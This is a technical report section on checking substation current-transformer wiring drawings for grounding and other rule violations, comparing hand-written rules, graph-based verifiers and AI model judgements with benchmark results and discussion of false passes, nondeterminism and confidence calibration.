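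| A circuit may go without a ground | An engineer's judgement |

Even a rule from the upper rows can be easy to get wrong. In American Wire Gauge, the usual measure of wire size in the United States, a larger number means a thinner wire. A program that checks whether the ground wire's gauge number is at least as large as that of the phase wires therefore applies the rule backwards. It would accept a number 14 ground wire beside number 12 phase wires and reject a number 10.

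Taberer and colleagues describe two accepted ways to ground an unused voltage transformer winding whose wires run back to the switchboard. The engineer chooses the second if electrical noise from the unused winding would disturb the one in use. A program can recognise either arrangement, but it cannot tell from the drawing whether noise is a problem, so that judgement is left to the engineer.

Rules also differ in how many steps they take to check. *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the width of fire exits as an example. A simple template compares a door's width with a fixed number, but the fire code makes the required width depend on how many people the building holds, which depends on its use and floor area. The rule on where a CT's ground belongs also takes more than one step, because the answer depends on whether the CT is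 in use.

### The cost of maintaining hand-written rules

Building designers have tried to automate their codes for more than fifty years. *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking* (Dimyadi and Amor, 2013) traces the work to 1969, when researchers turned a US steel design specification into decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the result for each. Engineers used these tables for at least 15 years, and in 1984 the US National Bureau of Standards produced SASE, a system for creating and maintaining them.

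SASE and the expert systems built on it eventually disappeared. *Modelling and accessing regulatory knowledge for computer-assisted compliance audit* (Dimyadi, Pauwels and Amor, 2016) attributes this partly to the cost of frequently updating the knowledge they held. Many later systems had the rules written into their program code, so even a minor amendment needed a programmer. Where the code was also proprietary, the experts who understood a regulation could not check whether the program applied it correctly. Rules are easier to inspect and replace when they are stored separately from the code, in if-then statements that a general program reads.

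Commercial products had trouble lasting too. BCAider, a checker for the Australian building code, was on sale from 1991 to 2005. Its successor, DesignCheck, never reached commercial use. In the United States, the organisation that writes the model building codes began publishing computer-readable versions in 2006, under the name SMARTcodes. This made the people who amended the text responsible for maintaining the computer-readable versions, which Dimyadi and Amor consider the right arrangement, but funding ran out in 2010.

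Singapore's system began by checking two-dimensional plans and in 2002 moved to three-dimensional models that store doors and walls as objects. A utility makes much the same change when it moves from line drawings to a design database.

Language models can now translate written rules into machine-readable form, but someone still has to check the result. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks*, in its 2026 review of earlier systems, still identifies this translation as the main bottleneck. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) warn that language models tend to produce incorrect or invented rules. They trained a model on Singapore regulations paired with working scripts, but had it write only the outline of each program. People fill in the details, because a model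 that wrote the whole script would be more likely to include plausible but wrong code.

In *ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the whole program and tests it against experts' answers. The experts first write an unambiguous version of the rule in plain text and label the relevant parts of a sample building as passing, failing or needing other action. The model writes a checker, runs it on the sample, compares the results with the labels and revises the code, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers then run the checker on a second building the model has not seen.

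Across ten requirements and four language models, the checkers agreed with the experts on 85% of the parts in the second building, compared with 47% when the models wrote the code without running it on the sample. DeepSeek-v4-flash, which an organisation can run on its own servers, reached 95% at an average cost of $1.20 per requirement. However, Anand and colleagues scored the best version from each run, so a utility that has to choose a version without knowing the answers could do worse.

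The finished checker is ordinary code that an engineer can read, and once approved it works as a deterministic verifier. But its quality depends on the labelled examples. If none of them includes a bus scheme with a shared ground, a checker can match every label and still draw the circuit boundary in the wrong place.

### Four operations on the graph

Ma and colleagues leave less of the programming to the model. Their system gives the model the rule in English and a library of prewritten functions, and the model picks a function and the part of the graph to run it on. For the grounding rule, the model produces a command naming the region "CT_secondary" and the function "check_grounding_uniqueness". The calculation is deterministic, but the model still chooses the region and function. A utility could have an engineer approve the command once and then reuse it.

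The functions use four operations. The first finds the connected components. Ma and colleagues obtain the number of components, c, from the Laplacian matrix L = D - A, where A records which nodes share an edge and D records how many edges each node has. c equals the number of times zero occurs among the eigenvalues of L.

A zero eigenvalue corresponds to a way of giving every node a number equal to the average of its neighbours' numbers. Within a connected component, this is possible only if all the numbers are the same, so each component adds exactly one independent solution and therefore one zero eigenvalue. A program that follows the edges finds the same number of components without rounding errors. It also lists the nodes in each component, which the other checks need.

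The ground count, g, is the number of nodes of type "ground" in the selected region. Ma and colleagues treat g = 1 as compliant, g = 0 as a missing ground and g > 1 as multiple grounding.

The label comparison gives every edge a 1 if its two ends have the same label and a 0 if they don't. It then multiplies these values, so a single mismatch makes the product 0. Ma and colleagues use it for polarity and phase.

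The loop count is E - V + c, where E is the number of edges, V the number of nodes and c the number of connected components. If the edges are added one at a time to V separate nodes, each edge either joins two components, which lowers the number of components by one, or falls within a component and closes a loop. Going from V components to c takes V - c edges, so the remaining E - V + c edges each close a loop.

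### A worked example

In one phase of an example CT circuit, current leaves the CT, passes through terminal T1 to the relay, and returns through terminal T2 in the relay panel and terminal T3 in the yard cabinet. The drafter has drawn a ground at both T2 and T3.

The graph has seven nodes (the CT, T1, the relay, T2, T3 and the two grounds) and seven edges. Five edges form the ring CT–T1–relay–T2–T3–CT, and the other two connect the grounds. This simple circuit uses only one of the relay's inputs, so one node is enough to represent it.

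| Version of the circuit | Nodes | Edges | Components | Ground connections | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two grounds, drawn as separate symbols | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two grounds, merged into one station earth | 6 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Compliant: ground at T2 only | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ground at T2 only, wire from T1 to relay missing | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The faulty circuit in the first row has one loop, as does the compliant circuit in the third. That loop is the normal path of the CT's signal. In the graph, the two ground symbols are dead ends, although in the station both connect to the same earth. Merging them into one node adds a second loop, the path for circulating current, which runs from T2 through the earth to T3 and back along the return wire.

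Stray current between the grounds can also take the longer path through the CT and the relay. The merged graph therefore has three closed paths, but the formula gives two because it counts only independent loops, and any two of the paths determine the third.

A program needs both versions of the graph because it should count grounds before merging them and count loops afterwards. Neither count shows where the ground is, so the third row would be the same if the ground were wrongly placed at T3, in the yard.

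The open circuit in the last row can be detected from the loop count but not from the number of components. A missing wire turns the ring into a chain, which is still in one piece, so c stays at 1.

Simard and Pong describe a case in which the extra loop led to the tripping of a 161 kV breaker, which cut off several customers. A maintenance crew preparing an insulation test had shorted and grounded the secondary terminals of a CT in the yard. The circuit was already grounded in the control room, about 800 feet away, and nearby power lines induced current in the loops between the two grounds. Some of that current, 2.08 amperes, flowed through the relay, which tripped the breaker. Crews had used the same method for more than 20 years without a problem. The ground in the yard was temporary, so no drawing check could have caught it.

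The loop count is more useful when all three phases are included. A circuit with three CTs, three relay inputs and two common points joined by the neutral wire has eight nodes and ten edges, so the formula gives 10 - 8 + 1 = 3 loops. Without the neutral, there are nine edges and two loops. The count therefore shows that the neutral is missing, even though readings are normal under balanced load.

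Two faults can cancel out in the loop count. Suppose the neutral is missing and the drafter has grounded both common points. With the grounds merged into one earth, the graph has nine nodes and eleven edges, which gives three loops, the same as a correct circuit, because the earth takes the place of the neutral wire. Only the ground count of two reveals the fault. A verifier should therefore run both checks and compare the loop count with the number expected for that type of circuit.

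### Where the published formulas fail

The formula for g counts the grounds in the region the model selected without checking what they connect to. Suppose the region contains two CT circuits, one with a correct ground and the other with none. The count is one, so the formula gives a false pass. If both circuits have a correct ground, the count is two, and the formula gives a false alarm.

A region that is too small can leave out a second ground, as a single sheet can, so g is again one. Counting the ground on a cable shield can also raise g, or make it one when the CT circuit has no ground.

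The program avoids all of these errors if it first finds each CT's connected component and then counts the grounds in that component. Ma and colleagues describe their example as two grounds in the same circuit, so they clearly intend the region to be one circuit, but the formula alone does not ensure this.

If the drafter left the phase label off both ends of a wire, the label comparison gives 1 and the wire passes, because Python, like many programming languages, treats two missing values as equal. The program has to check that both labels exist before it compares them. A region with no edges also passes, vacuously, because a product with no factors equals 1.

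The same comparison can reject correct wiring. A CT circuit often runs through several relays in series. Current leaves the first relay at its non-polarity terminal and enters the next at its polarity terminal, so the labels at the two ends of that wire should differ. Phase labels also differ at the neutral point, where wires labelled A, B and C all end at a terminal labelled N. Applying the formula to terminal numbers would reject nearly every wire, since a wire from X1 on a CT may correctly end at TS1-2 on a test switch.

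A better rule lists the pairs of labels that a wire may connect. Between a CT and the first relay, it would require the wire to connect polarity to polarity. Between two relays in series, it would require the wire to connect non-polarity to polarity. Someone has to write this list for each type of connection.

Every function that Ma and colleagues define returns either 0 or 1, even if a label is unreadable or a wire ends at an unmatched sheet reference. To report such cases, each function would need a third value, "undetermined", from the start.

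### Why a violation is easier to check than a pass

In the worked example, the evidence for the violation is the path from the first ground through T2 and T3 to the second. This path is a witness, meaning that if it is on the drawing, the circuit breaks the rule regardless of what the program misread elsewhere. An engineer can check the path's three connections against the drawing in a minute, and will see if the program extracted a connection that isn't there.

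A pass has no such path. It is a claim that no other ground anywhere in the drawing set connects to this circuit. One missed wire on another sheet can make the claim false, and the result would not show where to look for the missed wire.

This is reversed for the "at least one" half of the rule. "Exactly one ground" means at least one and at most one. One path from the CT to a ground proves that a ground exists, but to prove that a ground is missing, the program has to show that it followed every wire of the circuit and found none.

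Extraction errors also affect the two halves differently. If extraction misses the wire to the only ground, the program reports a missing ground, and an engineer who looks at the drawing finds the mistake. If it misses the wire to a second ground, the program reports a pass.

A program can still make a pass easier to check by listing every node in the circuit and every line that touches the circuit. If it also colours the circuit on the drawing, a reviewer can look for lines that leave the coloured area. This review takes longer than checking a witness, but it resembles the highlighter method that some utilities already use.

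A pass also depends on the verifier's assumptions. *ESBMC-GraphPLC* (2026), a verifier for the ladder diagrams that describe industrial control logic, assumes that the connections in a diagram never form a loop, but does not check this when it reads the file. If there is a loop, the search still finishes but may miss some of the paths it should verify. The assumption held for all three vendor-exported programs in the evaluation. It would fail for any working CT circuit, which has to contain a loop. A verifier should test such assumptions first and return "undetermined" if one fails.

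### Related checks on chips, circuit boards and control panels

Engineers who design chips and circuit boards routinely run electrical rule checks, which typically flag unconnected pins or two outputs wired together. These checks work well largely because the drawing software stores the connections, as a utility's design database does. Each part in the software's library also has typed pins, such as "input" or "output". A utility could add similar types to its own symbols and then check, for example, that a CT's secondary terminals always lead to a relay, a meter or a shorting link.

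*AMSchem* (2026) describes a program that draws chip schematics from a netlist and then checks them. Each symbol and wire has an identifier linking it to a netlist entry, so the program can find wires that touch but should be separate. It ties each violation to specific objects on the drawing, which lets a person check the violation and lets the program repair that part without redrawing the rest.

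This check works because the netlist specifies the intended connections. A utility usually starts with the drawing and has no such reference. It can compare the wiring diagram with the schematic, but this finds only differences between the two. If both show the same second ground, the comparison misses it, so the utility still has to run the grounding rule separately.

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Compliance Checking of Electrical Control Panels* (Barbara, Guarascio and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system that compared a finished panel with its schematic. A neural network finds the components in a photograph of the panel, and a logic program matches them with the components on the schematic. The program can pair only components of the same type and can use each one only once. It ranks the possible matches first by how few schematic components they leave unpaired, then by how well they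 keep the same neighbours, and then by how small the differences in position are. It reports any unpaired components as missing or extra.

The researchers trained the network on about 10,000 artificial images, made by placing pictures of components in an empty cabinet. On 32 photographs of real panels, it reached a mean average precision of 95%. The logic program made no errors on these images, so the whole system was as accurate as the neural network. A new schematic required only a new list of facts for the logic program, with no retraining. For panels with 75 components, matching took about two seconds on average and 18 seconds at most.

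The published rules compare which components are present and use position only to choose between possible matches. The network was trained to ignore cables as visual noise. A panel with every component in place but two wires swapped would therefore pass.

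## What tests show about AI models as checkers

Instead of using the program, a utility could ask an AI model to interpret the drawing and the rule itself and give a verdict, called a model judgement. Two studies from early 2026 tested model judgements on substation drawings, but both used models that are now old. Newer models read technical drawings far better, although the evidence for this comes from construction plans and diagrams of other kinds of circuit.

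### Ten defects and six models

In the larger study, Ma and colleagues introduced Vector-to-Graph. They collected 60 base cases from real schematics provided by a regional power utility in Guangdong, China. They then made 10 to 20 variants of each case by rotating, shifting or slightly rescaling it, or by adding noise. None of these changes affected the electrical meaning, and the resulting test set had about 900 drawings.

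The test covered six models in two set-ups. In one, the model received the written rule and an image of the schematic. In the other, it also received the circuit graph, and the deterministic verifier ran the checks. Average accuracy was 12% with only the rule and image, and 47% with the graph and verifier added.

| Model | From the image | With graph and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 50% |
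| GPT-5 | 50% | 60% |
| GLM-4.5V | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 60% |

The averages hide large differences between defects. The next table counts how many of the six models got each one right.

| Defect | From the image | With graph and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal number out of line with its terminal | 1 | 2 |
| Duplicate terminal number | 0 | 6 |
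| Missing terminal number | 0 | 4 |
| Ground in the wrong place | 1 | 2 |
| Several grounds on one circuit | 2 | 4 |
| No ground | 0 | 2 |
| Open circuit | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed polarity | 1 | 3 |
| Short between circuits | 1 | 1 |
| Missing phase | 1 | 4 |

Detection of duplicate terminal numbers improved most, which makes sense because a program only has to compare text once the labels are in the graph. No model in either set-up found the open CT circuit, a fault that can put a dangerous voltage across the gap. Ma and colleagues do not explain this result. The program may have checked the number of connected components, which a missing wire can leave unchanged, instead of the number of loops. The extraction may also have closed the gap because it was smaller than the extraction's tolerance.

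GPT-5 produced five of the seven correct results from images. With the graph and verifier, it caught three defects it had missed from the image: the duplicate number, the missing number and the reversed polarity. But it missed two that it had caught from the image, the misaligned terminal number and the short between circuits. If a utility had run both set-ups and investigated any violation reported by either, GPT-5 would have caught eight of the ten defects, missing the open circuit and the missing ground.

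The verifier is deterministic, but models using it scored from 10% to 70%. The difference must come from the work left to the models, such as choosing which part of the graph to check and which function to run, so each score measures the verifier and a particular model together. A program can easily count two grounds, but GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-72B still got that case wrong with the verifier available.

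Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributed:

| Set-up | Average accuracy | What suffered most |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47% | |
| Model picks no region and the whole graph is checked | about 39% | Wiring checks |
| No labels or other attributes on the nodes | about 34% | Polarity and phase |
| No verifier, so the model interprets the graph itself | about 28% | Grounding, down 20 points |
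| Image only | 12% | |

The graph alone raised accuracy from 12% to about 28%, and the verifier added roughly another 19 points. Even when given an explicit list of components and connections, the models often failed to apply a simple rule to it.

### What the scores leave out

Ma and colleagues define accuracy as the share of tasks correctly identified as compliant or violating, but their results list ten defects, all violations, and no compliant drawings. The results therefore do not measure false alarms, and a checker that called every drawing faulty would score 100% on this table.

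If every wrong result was a pass, the test results suggest a miss rate (the share of violations the models missed) of 88% when working from images and 53% with the graph and verifier.

Every function in the verifier returns only pass or fail, so random guessing would be right about half the time. A score of 12% on the image results therefore means that the models leaned heavily towards passing faulty drawings. Ma and colleagues describe these results as "near chance", which would make sense if each model had to pick one of ten defect types, since guessing would then score about 10%.

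The scores are also higher because Ma and colleagues tested each drawing in two orientations and counted a case as right if the model got either one right. A model that guessed independently each time would be right at least once in 75% of cases. An engineer who submits a drawing once cannot know whether the other orientation would have given a better answer. This rule probably helped the image readers more than the graph method, because Ma and colleagues found that the image readers often changed their answers when the drawing was rotated.

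It is also unclear how 60 base cases became ten marks per model. If each mark combines several cases, it may hide some misses. Ma and colleagues report that all the models missed the two grounds in one drawing when working from the image, but their table lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as correct on that defect.

Each model received ten marks, so each mark is worth ten percentage points. Across all six models, adding the graph and verifier corrected 23 wrong results and made 2 right ones wrong, which is very unlikely to be chance. For GPT-5, the counts were three and two, which could easily be chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that the graph helped the models that were weaker at reading images, but very little evidence about whether it helped GPT-5, the strongest.

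*RTLReviewBench* (2026) tests how well models review the code that describes a chip's circuits, and pairs each faulty design with a correct one. The twelve models rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking them for their reasoning before the verdict, instead of after it, removed much of this excess rejection. Models therefore have no fixed tendency to pass or reject, so a utility has to measure on its own drawings both how often a model misses faults and how often it rejects correct work.

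### One rule on twelve drawings

In the other substation study, Tan and colleagues tested only the rule that a CT secondary circuit must have a single ground. The two studies share three authors and a laboratory, so neither independently confirms the other. Tan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card, without a separate verifier.

The system works in three stages. The model first picks regions from the shrunken overview. It then reads each region closely and lists the symbols, connections and text, with a position and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each item. Finally, it uses these lists, the overview and the rule to report any errors, with their location, the reasoning and a certainty of high, medium or low. If readings of the same item from two regions conflict, the model keeps the one with the higher confidence score, but it flags the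 conflict for a person if the scores are similar or too low.

On 12 drawings, the system found 80% of the grounding violations that people had marked (a recall of 0.80), and 75% of its reports were correct (a precision of 0.75). For example, it noticed that a circuit was grounded at three relay outputs as well as at the CT. At a recall of 0.80, it would miss one in five of a utility's double grounds. Tan and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to misread text and ambiguous symbols.

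These figures are rough. Tan and colleagues tested the system on one drawing at a time, using the other 11 to adjust it, and averaged the 12 results. They report a standard deviation of only 0.06 for recall, which would require many violations per drawing, but they do not give the number. If each faulty drawing had one violation, its recall would be either 0 or 1, and an average of 0.80 would come with a standard deviation of about 0.4. They also say they tuned the confidence threshold on the drawing held back for testing, which would make the scores too favourable. They give no score for the same model reading the whole drawing in one step, so the benefit of the three stages is unknown.

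The Qwen2.5-VL-72B model that Ma and colleagues tested is from the same family and about ten times larger, but it failed on multiple grounds both from the image and with the graph. The smaller model had close-up views and instructions written for this one rule. The drawings also differed, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that how a utility sets up a check can matter as much as model size.

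### What newer models can read

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi et al., 2024) tested GPT-4o and other models on the rulebook of a student racing competition. The models had trouble finding the relevant rules and analysing engineering drawings. Progress since then has been fast, and much of it came in the second half of 2026.

Signal, a Russian company that makes construction management software, gave several AI models the same 40-page set of project documents with 14 known defects, according to the September 2026 ComNews news report *ИИ смог выявить 93% контрольных дефектов в проектной документации*. The defects included wrong dimensions, arithmetic mistakes, bad references between sheets, and quantities that differed between a drawing and a summary schedule. An engineer then reviewed the models' remarks.

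| Model | Remarks | Confirmed by the engineer | Known defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 21 | 13 of 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its best runs | 12 | 12 | 8 of 14 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 47 | 1 | 1 of 14, in part |

GPT-6 Astra made two remarks that were not confirmed, of which one was disputed and the other was false. Signal ran this test itself on a single set of construction documents, and it is developing its own AI checker. None of the reported defect types requires tracing a circuit. The result shows that a current model can compare sheets well, which would help with terminal schedules and parts lists, but it does not measure how well the model would find a second ground.

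In its run, GPT-5.6 Sol made 12 remarks, all of them right, but missed six of the 14 defects. An engineer who judged the model only by checking its remarks would not have noticed these false passes.

*CivilCADBench* shows a similar jump between the same two models on bridge and tunnel drawings. To answer its questions, a model has to connect a printed value with the object it describes. Each question has six options, of which one to four are correct, and the model has to select exactly the right ones, so a random guess has a 1 in 56 chance of success.

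| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| *CivilCADBench*, questions on one sheet | GPT-5.6 Sol, 72% | GPT-6 Astra, 93% |
| *CivilCADBench*, questions on a whole set | GPT-5.6 Sol, 69% | GPT-6 Astra, 95% |
| Guo and colleagues, connections in synthetic circuits | GPT-4o, 31% | GPT-5.6, 77% |

GPT-6 Astra did worst on questions about scope, such as which objects to include in a count, scoring 87%. Counting the grounds on one circuit involves this kind of question.

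Drawings are harder for AI models to read when the answer depends on relations between distant parts of a sheet. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with 377 questions about 107 large mechanical, architectural and transportation drawings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 53%; GPT-6 Astra was not tested. In a sample of errors, only 12% came from misreading text or symbols. In the largest group, 47%, the models identified the right objects but got the connection, path, order or correspondence between them wrong. In a CT circuit, for example, a model could read every terminal number correctly and still assign a ground wire to the wrong terminal.

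When Li and colleagues reran four models with the full drawing and four overlapping close-up crops, average accuracy rose from 36% to 49%. Asking the models to pick up to two regions and reread them, a method similar to that of Tan and colleagues, raised average accuracy only to 41%. The rereading method lowered accuracy on mechanical drawings from 44% to 36%.

*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 196 review tasks on real construction documents, many of them with defects that experts had added. The agents often failed before they reached the engineering question because they had not found the relevant sheet or detail. Tools that turned the documents into structured data raised scores by 32 points on technical questions about details and by 21 points on conflicts between drawings and specifications. With the same tools, scores fell slightly on tasks that required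 close inspection of the drawing, such as checking whether a note described the object it pointed to.

Tests on electrical diagrams give mixed results. In *CircuitReason-1k* (2026), the best system solved 84.8% of 1,000 textbook circuit problems, but accuracy fell on problems that needed many steps. *SchGen* (2026) used models such as GPT-5 to redraw circuit-board schematics and found that they had difficulty telling connected wires from wires that only crossed, so people had to correct the results. Neither paper tests a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra on the ten substation defects. GPT-6 Astra would probably do much better than the 12% average from images, but how much better is unknown.

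Stronger models may also gain less from having a task split into steps. Guo and colleagues compared reading a diagram in one step with listing the components first and the connections afterwards. The two-step method raised the connection score of a small, specially trained model from 80% to 92%, but lowered GPT-5.6's from 81% to 77%. This fits GPT-5's small gain from the graph in the substation test. Neither method in Guo's comparison used a program to apply a rule, so the result is not evidence against using a verifier.

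### Drawing well and checking well

Models have also become much better at making technical drawings. In *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now* (October 2026), the architect Gallagher describes giving 13 models sketches of a simple house and a reference set of drawings from another project. Every model released before September made significant layout errors in the floor plans. Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, produced a set of drawings that he judged good enough for a building permit.

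Opus 5.5 drew the edges of the roof incorrectly in its first draft, and Gallagher sent written comments and two rounds of marked-up drawings before the final version. He gave the weaker models less feedback or none, so the comparison was uneven. He was also judging architectural drawings, in which an error often shows up as an odd shape. A missing neutral link in a wiring diagram is harder to spot because it leaves only blank space.

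How well a model draws is a poor predictor of how well it reads drawings. In *CivilCADBench*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol for redrawing a page (81 out of 100 against 60) but answered fewer questions correctly (60% against 72%). A utility should therefore not choose a checker because it produces good drawings.

Copying a drawing is also much easier for a model than working out a new one. GPT-6 Astra scored 91 for rebuilding a printed page as a CAD file, but when it adapted a page to new dimensions, it wrote only 48% of the changed values correctly. In one task it calculated the length of a reinforcing bar as 7,902 mm instead of 8,712 mm and left another bar unchanged, so all the totals were wrong. Leaving the original page unchanged would have earned a higher overall page score. If utilities start using models to adapt wiring diagrams from one project to another, the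 results may look professional but contain similar errors, which the checker will have to find.

### Why repeated runs differ

Signal ran GPT-5.6 Sol four times on the same documents and received between 5 and 12 remarks per run, according to ComNews. A deterministic verifier would have produced the same list each time.

A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, then selects one. A setting called temperature controls the selection. At higher temperatures, the model sometimes picks less likely tokens, so its answers vary by design. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, which should give the same answer every time. Tan and colleagues used temperature zero to make their results deterministic.

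Setting a model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs for identical requests. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical requests at that setting. GPT-4o mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B less than a tenth of the time. Both are small, older models, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

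The usual explanation starts with rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, the sum rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

If the additions always happened in the same order, rounding would produce the same error every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why the order changes, drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab. A provider's server processes requests from several customers together in a batch. The size of the batch can affect how the software divides up the calculation, which can change the order of the additions. The same drawing can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how many other requests the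 server is processing at that moment.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences on several types of graphics processor and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Even a tiny difference can therefore reverse the verdict when "compliant" and "violation" are almost equally likely. In a long review, an early difference can also change which sheets the model compares next, so later remarks diverge too.

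Two runs can have the same average score but be right about different questions. In the three runs by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores looked fairly stable, at 54%, 54% and 50%. A utility needs to know whether the verdict on a particular drawing changes, which an average doesn't show.

Repeating a check can therefore be useful, but it matters how the results are combined. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of finding a certain defect in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of three runs finds it is 1 - 0.6³, or 78%. The chance that at least two find it is only 35%, so a majority vote would be less likely to find the defect than a single run. Keeping every remark finds more defects but also collects the false alarms from all three runs. Real runs are not fully independent. If a symbol is too small for the model to read, for example, the model may miss the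 defect every time.

*DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system for reviewing circuit boards in which several copies of a model review the same group of components in parallel. Another model then compares the reviews. It treats findings that appear in several runs as more reliable, and checks a finding from only one run against the schematic and the manufacturer's data before deciding whether to keep it. This avoids discarding a defect merely because only one run found it, but a model still makes the final decision. Dumont and colleagues work for the company that sells the system and publish no accuracy figures.

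### Whether stated confidence helps

Many systems have the model output a confidence score with each answer and send low-confidence answers to a person. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Tan and colleagues use confidence scores throughout their system but do not test whether the scores are calibrated.

*VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of expert visual tasks in the life sciences, had models rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For the seven models with enough data, answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. But even among these confident answers, no model was right more than 30% of the time.

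One reason may be that a model's stated confidence has little to do with how it reached its answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Its confidence in what it had seen barely changed in roughly 64% to 73% of cases. After training intended to improve calibration, this rose to 70% to 79%, so the confidence depended even less on the reasoning.

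These results come from other kinds of images, and a larger model may do better on wiring diagrams. A utility can check by grouping past verdicts by stated confidence and comparing the share that were right in each group. If answers rated 0.9 are right no more often than those rated 0.6, the scores don't help the utility decide what to review.

Compliance checking also requires the model to find every relevant item, and calibrating its confidence scores would not ensure that. Tan and colleagues attach scores to the items the model has read, so a second ground symbol that the model overlooks has no score. Every item on the list may be correct and have a confidence of 0.95, and the verdict of "one ground" may still be wrong.

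The confidence threshold can also create false passes. Tan and colleagues set it at 0.6 for detecting a violation. If a model flags a possible second ground with a confidence of 0.5, and the software drops everything below the threshold, the engineer receives a clean report. Tan and colleagues' design allows for a list of doubtful items that need expert judgement, and findings like this have to appear on it.

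### Defects that no written rule covers

A program can find only the kinds of defect someone has written a rule for. Dumont and colleagues point out that an ordinary electrical rule check confirms that a microcontroller's reset pin is connected to something, but not that it is connected to the reset circuit the manufacturer specifies. Their system takes the netlist directly from the design file, so it does not have to read an image. It finds each component's datasheet, extracts the pin functions and voltage limits, and compares them with the schematic pin by pin. This can reveal two swapped pins, or a 3.3-volt signal on an input designed for 1.8 volts.

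Protection drawings have similar errors. In the field case with two sets of CTs at the same panel, the relay was connected to the set with the wrong ratio. Each circuit could still have had one ground, complete wiring and correct terminal numbers. A model that also had the relay settings and the equipment list might have detected that the ratios did not match. A utility can write a rule for such an error once it knows about it, but a model may be able to find the first example.

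The Signal trial suggests the same thing. ComNews reports that models can notice abnormal values and trace a discrepancy on one sheet to the total that depends on it. GPT-6 Astra found 13 known defects but made 21 confirmed remarks. Some of the extra remarks may have concerned the same defects, but others may have concerned real problems that were not on Signal's list.

Models were less reliable and more likely to make false remarks when they had to interpret building standards themselves. Signal also found that a general instruction to "check the project" was not enough, and that different types of error needed separate searches. A utility that wants a model to look for unexpected defects should therefore still give it specific comparisons, such as the schematic against the relay manual or the new sheet against the one it replaces.

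Engineers need to check a model's explanation as well as its verdict. *RTLReviewBench* found that models justified some correct verdicts with false claims about the design. A model might correctly report that a CT circuit breaks the grounding rule but name the wrong terminal as the second ground. If the engineer accepts the remark without tracing the connection, the drafter could remove the proper ground and leave the faulty one in place.

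## Deciding which verdicts a program, a model or an engineer may give

A false pass usually ends the check, while a false alarm mostly wastes an engineer's time. A utility therefore has to decide separately whether each program or model may report violations and whether it may clear a drawing, which means passing it without anyone else having to confirm the result.

| Division of work | Who gives the pass | Main advantage | Main risk |
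|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | Model | Needs no graph and no program for each rule | Missed faults leave no trace |
| The model extracts and selects, a program decides | Program | The calculation is repeatable | The program checks wrong or incomplete data |
| The model may add findings but not clear | Program or engineer | Can catch faults that no rule covers | More false alarms |
| Two routes must agree | Both together | Each can expose the other's mistakes | Both make the same mistake |
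| An engineer decides every case, or only disputed ones | Engineer, at least in disputed cases | Can use knowledge that is not on the drawing | Takes time, or misses faults that nobody disputes |

### A model that decides alone

Tan and colleagues give the model most of the authority. Their system's final report lists validated parts of the drawing as well as errors and doubtful items, so the model itself approves the validated parts. The method also works on scans.

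A provider can change a model without changing its name. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right in one domain. When the researchers ran the other seven ten times each, every answer was wrong. By April, the model got most of those seven right under the same name. A utility that had tested the model in March would not have known that its figures were out of date, and the next change could make the model worse.

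The failures were also hard to correct with instructions. A prompt written to fix them reduced wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals, the equivalent of false passes. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which develops a rule engine as an alternative to model verdicts.

### What "deterministic" covers

The six models that used the fixed verifier of Ma and colleagues scored between 10% and 70%, because each model chose its own region and function. A language model had also helped build the graph. Only the final calculation behind each verdict was therefore deterministic.

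Wrong input data can also make a program give a wrong verdict. *Seed-Anchored Budget-Bounded Graph Rendering for Question Answering* (2026) reports that language models extracting graphs from power-grid data moved numbers between components with similar names. If this happened to a CT ratio, a program would compare the wrong ratio with the relay settings, even if its arithmetic was correct. The paper recommends taking numbers from the original data file instead.

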